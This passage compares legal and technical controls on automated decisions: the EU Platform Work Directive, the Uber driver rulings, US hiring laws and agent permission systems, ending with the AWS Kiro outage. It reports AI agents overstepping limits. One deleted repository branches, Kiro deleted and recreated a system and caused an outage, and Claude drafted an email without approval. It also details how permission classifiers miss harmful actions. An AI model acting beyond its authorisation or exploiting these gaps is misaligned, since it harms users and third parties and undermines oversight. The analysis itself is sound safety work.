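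The bank could protect applicants before the loan is made without having an officer decide every approval. It could prevent its agent from lending whenever the repayments exceed what the applicant has left after living expenses, which would have stopped Ana's loan. Officers could then decide the cases close to that limit, where a change in rent or working hours might make the loan unaffordable. The people-or-things rule doesn't allow this arrangement, because it requires an officer to decide any loan that affects a person, even one the applicant can easily afford.

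## Employment law: machines that screen, rank and dismiss

Credit law mostly lets a machine decide and protects the applicant afterwards, but an EU directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. This requirement may be the closest legal match to the reservation, the half of the people-or-things rule that concerns people. It doesn't cover hiring. New York City and several US states regulate hiring software with measures such as notices, audits and explanations.

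### Dismissal by a human being

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers digital platforms that organise people's work and use automated systems to monitor or manage them. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker.

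Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10(5) has no exceptions for contract, law or consent, so a platform can't comply by offering a review after the driver has already lost income. It also protects self-employed workers, whom labour law often leaves out. The National Law Review points out that Article 10(5) goes further than the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some systems but does not require a human to make these decisions.

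Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies either. If a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that a driver smells of alcohol, the article, read literally, prevents the platform's software from suspending the driver's account until an employee has decided to do so. A large platform can tolerate this requirement because it can keep someone on duty overnight.

The directive also gives workers rights that the people-or-things rule omits. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension or dismissal by the day it takes effect, provide a contact person with the authority to discuss it, and answer a request for review within two weeks. A driver whom an employee has wrongly dismissed therefore has some way to find the mistake and get it corrected. These rights don't extend to workers who count as business users under a separate EU regulation.

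The reservation is broader than Article 10(5) in other respects. The directive does not require a human to make the decision to reject a new courier, because rejection doesn't end an existing account. The platform must tell applicants about its automated systems before recruitment starts, and those systems may not process data about applicants' emotional state. Software may reject applicants within those limits and those of Article 22.

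Software is also allowed to allocate jobs and set pay, which leaves a possible loophole, because an app can keep a rider's account open but offer almost no work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were sick or on strike. A judge could treat such a loss of work as a decision of equivalent detriment, but would have to settle how few shifts amount to a suspension. The moment of decision would also be hard to identify, since a rider can lose a month's income through hundreds of small allocations.

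EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Sweden had implemented parts of it. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Trade unions fear that some governments will use implementation to weaken existing labour law, although under the directive it is not a valid reason to do so (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Until Germany implements the directive, a driver in Berlin generally has to rely on Article 22.

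The delay could harm drivers. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey doesn't show that human managers would have made fewer mistakes. But the cleared workers had already lost access to their accounts, which is a good reason to involve a human before a suspension rather than after.

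### How Uber's human reviewers failed in court

A platform could try to satisfy Article 10(5) by having an employee click "confirm". The directive requires the people who oversee automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them, and protects those people from dismissal for doing their job. But it sets these conditions for oversight of the systems in general and doesn't repeat them for the employee who ends a particular driver's contract. Judges will probably have to work out what counts as a real decision by that employee, as Dutch judges have done under the GDPR.

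On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required those employees to consider facts beyond the software's output. The law firm De Clercq adds that both employees had to agree, and that a lower court had accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

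The appeal court rejected Uber's account for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers the risk team in Kraków had spoken to before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent. In a note on the judgments, the barrister Jacob Turner quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (Turner 2023).

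The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court.

The ruling's emphasis is right, because a written protocol and two employees prove little about what happened in a particular case. A company needs records showing what its staff considered and what other decisions they could have made. An interview with the driver is useful evidence but not conclusive, because it can take place after the outcome is settled. Figures on how often staff clear flagged drivers would also help, though a low figure could mean either that the software is accurate or that staff defer to it.

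The fourth driver's request for information about the automated processing also failed, because a human had made the decision and the appeal court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions that are solely automated. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) objects that people also have an interest in an explanation when a human takes the final decision but an algorithm played a crucial part, and prefers the broader reading that the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. The Platform Work Directive largely solves this problem, because its right to an explanation covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports.

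Biber (2024) explains in *Between Humans and Machines* that, in addition to ruling on dismissal, the court treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud as automated decisions. Each of these can affect a driver's income, so a strict rule reserving decisions that affect people for humans would require a dispatcher to approve every ride. Approval would probably take too long for waiting passengers. Requiring a human for suspensions, but only transparency and explanations for assigning rides, would be more workable.

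Even the line between suspension and dismissal is disputed. In the case that led to the Dutch authority's fine of August 2026, Uber maintains that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber also says low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all, including in some permanent deactivations. Under Article 10(5), the length of a suspension would no longer matter, because a human has to decide on short ones too.

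### What American hiring rules require

Five American measures apply to software that helps choose employees. None of them contains a general requirement that a human make the decision.

| Measure | Notice | Bias audit | Reasons | Appeal or human review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | At least 10 business days before use | Independent, every year | No | No | Enforcement began in July 2023 |
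| Illinois, HB 3773 | Yes | No | No | No | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes | No | After an adverse outcome | Yes, within limits | Due on 1 January 2027, subject to xAI's legal challenge |
| California, civil rights rules | No | No, but testing can count as evidence | No | No | Took effect on 1 October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Before use | No | On request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions for hiring | Compliance date of 1 January 2027 |

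New York City's law is the only one of the five that requires a bias audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 400 men and 30 of 400 women. The rates are 12.5% and 7.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.6. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer may publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not show whether the tool marks down older or disabled applicants.

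Employers can also avoid the law by giving the software a smaller formal role. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules conclusions that people reached by other means. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used tools covered by the law, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

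Illinois focuses instead on the result. An employer may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. It must also tell people that it uses AI for these purposes. Unlike the people-or-things rule, the law protects people from unequal treatment whether or not a recruiter makes the final choice. It does not help an applicant whom the software misjudges for a reason unrelated to any protected group, such as misreading the dates on a CV.

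Colorado's original AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The 2026 replacement drops those duties and focuses on disclosure. A rejected applicant can learn what part the technology played, correct inaccurate personal data and, within limits, have a human reconsider the decision. The new law resembles the European credit directive more than Article 10(5), because a machine may still reject the applicant first.

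California's civil rights regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person understands the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the people-or-things rule's standard for a human decision. But an employer that leaves hiring to software may not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

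Federal politicians have tried to override such state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's original Act by name. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so employers still have to comply with these laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

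### Suing the company that sells the software

Regulations like these mostly place duties on the employer, but an applicant may suspect that the fault lies in software that many employers share. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

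Mobley's claim faced a difficulty because Workday would never have been his employer. American discrimination statutes cover employers, employment agencies and, in most cases, an employer's agents. ("Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf.) Mobley argued that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which their own staff used to do.

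In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, allowed that theory to proceed. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions, unlike a spreadsheet, which only applies the filter an employer sets. She rejected the alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, which other rejected applicants over 40 could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

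Workday argues in its defence that its customers control the hiring process and make the decisions. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, made much the same argument about its scores, and it raises the same factual question of how heavily customers rely on the output. One advantage of the agency theory over requiring human decisions is that a vendor that might be liable has more reason to check whether its software keeps rejecting the same person. A recruiter who sees only the applicants for one vacancy can't know that the software has rejected one of them a hundred times elsewhere, and the vendor is much better placed to find out.

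California's civil rights rules already adopt a version of this theory by treating anyone who carries out a traditional function of the employer, including through an automated system, as an agent. Federal enforcement has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral practices with unequal effects. That leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs, who must find out that software rejected them before they can sue.

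### One applicant, from advert to offer

The imaginary bank is hiring one person for a branch. Leah is 54 and worked in customer service for twelve years, then spent eight years caring for her mother.

The first stage is sourcing. The bank's software shows the advert to 20,000 people who resemble those who clicked on earlier adverts, most of them under 40. Leah isn't among them and hears about the job only because a friend forwards her the advert. Other people like her never hear about it, and because nobody has rejected them, they have no decision to appeal against.

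A thousand people apply, and a machine-learning filter screens out 600 of them within minutes. Leah gets through because she mentioned recent volunteering at a credit union. The software then ranks the remaining 400 by their similarity to the bank's best-rated current staff. Few of those staff have had long career breaks, and Leah comes 212th.

The recruiter has time to read only the top 40 applications, reads them carefully, and discards several of the highest-ranked. Twenty people record video interviews, which software also scores. A manager meets five of them and makes an offer to one. Leah's application remains "under consideration" until the new employee signs the contract, when the system sends Leah a polite rejection.

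The bank could truthfully say that the manager chose the new employee, but 960 of the 1,000 applicants, including Leah, had been eliminated before anyone read their applications.

The table shows which steps each law would apply to if the bank were hiring in that law's jurisdiction. Some entries are uncertain because several of the laws are new.

| Step | New York City | Illinois | Colorado | California privacy rules | GDPR, Article 22 |
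|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Usually no |
| Screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking | If it outweighs other criteria | Yes | Yes | Probably, for unread applicants | If the recruiter relies on it heavily |
| Scored interview | If the score outweighs other criteria | Yes | Yes | If no human weighs the score | If the manager relies on it heavily |
| Offer by a manager | Usually no | If AI still plays a part | If AI still affects the outcome | No | No |

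The laws are consistent on screening, where software rejects people outright, but differ on ranking, which has the same effect on Leah. The recruiter read about only 40 applicants, and rank was the only factor for the other 360. In New York City the bank might still argue that the ranking was only one factor, because the recruiter also considered the experience and writing style of those 40. It makes more sense to ask how much weight the ranking had for each applicant than for the process as a whole. The SCHUFA judgment suggests the same approach.

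The table omits the Platform Work Directive because the bank isn't a digital labour platform. If Leah got the job and the bank's software later suspended her, Article 10(5) wouldn't protect her, although it would protect a courier who delivered the bank's parcels through an app. National employment law or Article 22 of the GDPR might protect her, but neither contains the directive's simple requirement that a human make the decision.

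Under the people-or-things rule, a human would have to decide each of the 999 rejections. At five minutes per application, that is about 83 hours of reading for one vacancy. The bank could shorten the work by setting a few clear requirements that applicants can check for themselves, or by closing the advert after 200 applications. It could also keep the ranking and have the recruiter read the top 40 applications plus 20 chosen at random from the 360 ranked lower. Leah would have only a 1 in 18 chance of being chosen. But if several of those 20 were strong candidates with career breaks, the recruiter would have good reason to distrust the ranking and read the rest.

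## How agent permission systems sort actions

A permission system is the part of an agent product that allows an action, blocks it or asks a human first. Unlike data protection, credit and employment law, which impose duties on companies, it can stop an agent in the middle of a task. A company that adopted the people-or-things rule would have to build that rule into its permission system.

### From request to execution

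Suppose the bank tells a server agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder of old files. The permission system first compares the command with fixed rules. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule lets it run, and in some products an ask rule sends it to a human. If no rule matches, a human or a classifier decides. The classifier is usually a second AI model that reads the proposed action and part of the conversation. The software then runs the command or returns a refusal to the agent, which can try another way to do the task or ask the user.

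Fixed rules are quick and predictable, but they cover only what their author anticipated. A classifier can handle a command that nobody has listed, but it may treat the same command differently each time. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that only a small share of actions need its classifier, because allowlists and sandboxing (running code in an isolated environment) already cover many commands. When its classifier gave inconsistent results on a test case, such as allowing it six times and blocking it four times, the instructions were usually too vague.

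In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. The proposals aimed to spare users effort, to state permissions with mathematical precision, or to enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgment, but none fully achieved all three. The commercial products tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot, for example, once created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval".

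### Four properties of an action

Most of these systems sort actions by some combination of four properties:

- whether the action only reads something or also changes it
- whether someone can undo the change
- whether the action stays inside a boundary the user trusts, such as a project folder or the company's own network
- whether the user authorised it

People who approve actions themselves weigh similar factors. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions, privileged access and the use of sensitive data.

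Most agent actions look safe when judged by safeguards, human involvement and reversibility. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of almost a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

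Whether an action is reversible or read-only is a poor guide to how it affects people. An engineer can reconnect a household's electricity in seconds, but the family will still have spent the night without heating. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records was among the riskiest groups of actions in Anthropic's data, with an average risk score of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Opening a record may change nothing, but showing it to the wrong person violates the patient's privacy.

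### The Model Context Protocol's labels

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Whoever publishes a tool can attach four labels to it:

- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite something, rather than only add to it.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the same call has no further effect.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside entities that nobody can list in advance, as a web search does. A tool that only reads the agent's own memory is closed.

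According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), software should default to caution and assume that an unlabelled tool can change things, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The labels are only hints, because a publisher can get them wrong or lie. An agent product might skip confirmation for a tool labelled read-only by a trusted publisher, but it should not skip it for a tool from an unknown one.

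None of the labels refers to people. The table applies them to five tools that the bank or the electricity supplier might use and adds a column for people's rights. A dash means the label doesn't apply because the tool doesn't change anything.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world | Affects a person's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for electricity prices | Yes | – | – | Yes | No |
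| Delete the bank's own forecasts | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Add a missed payment to a customer's record | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Refund £4 to a customer | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Disconnect a household | No | Depends | Yes | No | Yes |

The missed payment and the refund have the same labels, although the first may prevent the customer from getting a loan and the second gives them money. Software that warned only about destructive tools would warn the bank before it lost its forecasts, but not before it damaged someone's credit record.

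In March 2026 the project had five open proposals for more labels, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together. A label for sensitive data could help identify tools that handle customer records, but probably wouldn't identify one that changes a fraud threshold. The Model Context Protocol project also warns that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has, so no label on a single tool can fully describe that risk.

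### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and constant prompting leads people to stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic tuned it mainly to stop mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user intended. At the company, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a remote code repository.

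An action can reach one of three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do commands that match the user's own narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

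The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is tuned to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They do not receive the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive but wrong, or the results of its tool calls, which could contain hostile instructions.

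The default rules for blocking an action fall into four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data**, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal files outside the company.
- **Weakening security**, such as turning off logs.
- **Crossing trust boundaries**, such as running code from an unfamiliar source.
- **Bypassing review or affecting others**, such as releasing software straight to a live service or changing shared resources.

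Auto mode's rules about affecting others are its closest match to the people-or-things rule. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a computing task, and the agent picks the task with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block the cancellation, partly because the task might belong to someone else. This reason resembles the claim test for whether an action affects a person, but the "others" in these rules are mostly colleagues who share a computer system, rather than people such as loan applicants.

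When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday use and on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones.

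Suppose the bank's agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous:

- harmless actions blocked: 0.004 × 9,980 ≈ 40
- dangerous actions allowed: 0.17 × 20 ≈ 3.4

The classifier would block about 40 harmless actions and let three or four of the 20 dangerous ones pass. Fewer than a third of the actions it blocked would be dangerous. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so between two and six of the dangerous actions could pass.

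The first stage alone would miss only one or two of the 20 dangerous actions, but would block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 800 of those blocks but lets through about two more dangerous actions. That may be worthwhile for a programmer whose mistakes are easy to repair. It is harder to justify if the two actions disconnect families, who gain nothing from the time the supplier saves.

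In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's documentation now describes it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

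Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester received one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

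The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people are probably more careful with their own systems. But an employee who approves actions affecting strangers may also have little to lose and could be just as careless.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

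Despite these results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The people-or-things rule would not require this review if the change affected nobody's rights.

### Confirmation at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer. When Michael and Roesner tested it in mid-2026, it was off by default, and users could switch it on for a whole session but not for particular tools. The reviewer rates an action's risk and how clearly the user authorised it, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one of their tests, it gave low authorisation ratings to 76 actions that were outside the user's instructions. It blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that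 their effects were small or reversible.

In ordinary chats, ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve such actions in advance. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings and no way to approve or refuse actions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without the permission it needed in an ordinary chat. When OpenAI launched agent mode in July 2025, it said ChatGPT would request permission before taking consequential actions such as purchases.

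Google described its rules for agents in the Chrome browser in December 2025. The agent must ask the user to confirm before it signs in with a saved password, makes a payment, sends a message, or opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Google's rules list more of the actions that need confirmation, while OpenAI's left more to the model's judgment of what is consequential. Both companies' agents ask the user, so if a landlord's agent is about to email a tenant a notice to leave, Chrome would ask the landlord.

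### What the developers' usage policies require

Developers' usage policies, which businesses accept when they use a company's models, come much closer to restricting AI by whether an action affects people or only things. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, housing, employment, education and insurance. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions that materially harm individual rights without human supervision in high-risk fields such as employment, finance and housing. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain decisions about consumers, including those on loan approvals, employment and housing, before they become final.

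Anthropic's version is closest to the reservation, because the professional must act before the decision takes effect. "Human supervision" is a weaker requirement, which an employee watching a screen of automatic refusals might satisfy. Google's policy also covers only harmful decisions, unlike the people-or-things rule.

OpenAI's list also includes critical infrastructure, so it does not separate people from things. The electricity supplier would need human review of a high-stakes decision about its network even if the decision did not affect any particular customer's rights.

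The policies are also hard to enforce. A rejected applicant is not a party to the bank's contract with the developer and generally can't rely on it in court. The developer can cut off a customer that breaks the terms, but it may not know when one does. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that seems to act alone may have its work reviewed later by a person, which Anthropic cannot observe. A prompt may also mention a loan officer who never reads the file.

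### Whose permission counts

Permission systems chiefly protect the user's belongings and intentions, while the laws on automated decisions protect third parties. Research on permissions has much the same focus as the products. In Michael and Roesner's survey, the systems that specified a threat guarded against either leaks of sensitive data or an agent departing from its task. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicted people's permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, using data from 205 participants, but those decisions were about sharing the participants' own data. If a bank used such a system, even perfect predictions of the bank's wishes would not protect its applicants.

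The order of rules inside auto mode's classifier shows how much depends on the user. Anthropic's documentation describes four levels:

1. Hard blocks apply whatever the user wants. The built-in one concerns sending sensitive data outside the user's trusted systems.
2. Soft blocks cover most other dangerous actions.
3. Listed exceptions override soft blocks.
4. A user who specifically describes the exact action can override the remaining soft blocks.

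A general request, such as "clean up the repo", is not enough for the last level.

This order makes sense if the project belongs to the user, but it protects other people less well. For example, one default rule blocks the agent from posting live personal data, such as someone's email address, in a public or shared code discussion. According to Anthropic, the user can clear this block by naming the details and the recipient, so the address can be posted without anyone asking the person it belongs to.

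The user's authorisation is often not enough to make an agent's action lawful. Uber could not make its driver suspensions lawful by showing that it had told its software to carry them out. If the bank explicitly tells its agent to refuse Ana's loan, the refusal passes a permission system's check for the user's authorisation, but that authorisation alone satisfies neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the people-or-things rule.

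### What a command does not reveal

To apply the people-or-things rule, a classifier would need to know who has an interest in the thing the agent is about to change, what the change will lead to, and whether a suitable human has already decided. Suppose the supplier's agent proposes this database command:

`UPDATE meters SET status = 0 WHERE id = 88213`

The command identifies a meter but not who depends on it. The meter could serve a family or an empty warehouse, and setting its status to zero could cut off the power or stop a duplicate reading. However well a classifier interprets the rule, it could not sort the action from the command alone.

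Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with ownership, which is simpler than rights. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with instructions that often left the limits unclear. The agents' permission checkers approved most of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed: 54% in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Using more capable models did not reliably help. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them, such as "delete only your own files", appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls.

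When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions, and the agents proposed none when they repeated the tasks. The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous and the added rules were complete, so neither result measures how often such errors happen in ordinary work. But the results suggest that a company should state its limits precisely before it buys a better model.

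Precise limits were still not enough when a command identified its target only by number. In a common test setup, checkers given only the rules and the commands missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations. Checkers also given the results of earlier lookups, which showed who owned each job, missed 4%. A classifier for the people-or-things rule would need similar background information about meters, applications and badges.

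Giving a classifier more context creates a security problem, because the results of tool calls can contain text written by an attacker. Anthropic withholds these results from its classifier mainly for this reason. Anthropic also found that the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it received both the results and the agent's explanations. Yang and colleagues found that extra information reduced misses overall only once the rules were explicit, which may partly explain why their results differ from Anthropic's.

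The company can reduce the problem by supplying selected facts that it has checked itself. Claude Code already reports to its classifier whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that might discard it, and Anthropic lets companies attach their own notes to the results of tool calls. The supplier could add "occupied home" to the result of each relevant meter lookup. But the note would depend on the supplier's records, which may not show that someone in the house uses a dialysis machine.

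Account permissions can settle some questions of ownership without a classifier. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running scientific work on shared computers. Each agent uses its user's identity and has only that user's privileges, and the system can require the user to approve actions that change something. These limits help protect other researchers' work from the agent. They would not protect a loan applicant from a bank's agent, because the bank's account is supposed to be able to refuse applications.

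The bank could also give its agents narrower tools. Instead of general access to the database, the loan agent could have one tool for requesting documents and another for refusing an application. The bank could then write an ask rule for the second tool, which would force a prompt even in auto mode. Unlike the command above, the tool's name would show that the action refuses an application. The bank would still have to send the prompt to an officer with the authority and time to decide. It would also need to write its rules carefully, because user-written policies blocked less overreach than approving each action did in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

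Narrow tools work best when the agent acts on one person directly. An electricity supplier could require an employee's approval for the tool that disconnects a household. That would stop its account agent from cutting off a family in debt on its own, but its network agent could still switch off the line that supplies the whole street.

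## Physical systems and infrastructure: harm that reaches people through things

When the AI agent managing an electricity supplier's network switches off the line to a street, it acts only on the supplier's equipment, but every household on the street loses power. Letting an agent act alone on things is therefore safe only if someone can tell in advance which of those actions will hurt people.

### Three routes from a thing to a person

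People can depend on a thing, be near it or be inside it.

Dependence covers power, water and the computer systems that hospitals run on. The harm from an interruption depends on how long it lasts compared with people's backup supply. A patient whose home ventilator has a four-hour battery will be fine if the network agent cuts the line for ten minutes but may die if it stays off for five hours. The agent sends the same command in both cases. Backups give an engineer time to restore the supply, provided the engineer knows that somebody needs it.

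When people are close to the equipment, there is far less time to prevent harm. The network agent might reconnect a power line while a crew is repairing it, and the crew would get a shock before anyone could intervene. Vehicles and factory machinery can hurt people just as quickly.

Some actions are dangerous only if someone is inside a room. The bank might protect its servers with a system that floods the room with carbon dioxide during a fire. An agent that set it off to save the servers could suffocate a technician. Someone could also enter a minute after the agent checks that the room is empty.

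The target and data tests for whether an action affects a person would miss all these examples. The claim test would catch the supply cut, because customers have a claim to the supply, but would miss the crew and the technician, who have no claim to the line or the gas. The circumstances test would cover everyone, if somebody foresaw the harm.

A defender of the rule can fairly reply that these actions affect people's rights, so the permission never covered them. But then the permission would cover little on an electricity network, where almost every line eventually reaches a home or a workplace. An engineer would have to decide each switching operation, including those needed within seconds to prevent a blackout. Engineers already have protections that don't rely on such decisions. A repair crew can padlock a switch open so that no colleague or software can close it, and a gas system can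 sound an alarm and wait before it discharges.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage in December 2025 that involved Kiro, its own AI coding tool. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the software ran. For 13 hours, customers could not use a system for exploring their AWS costs. Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

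A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, but Amazon disputes the explanation. In its public reply, the company blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

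Several employees told the Financial Times that another of Amazon's AI tools had caused a second, earlier disruption. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". After publication, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the disruption happened elsewhere in the company, but outsiders can't check.

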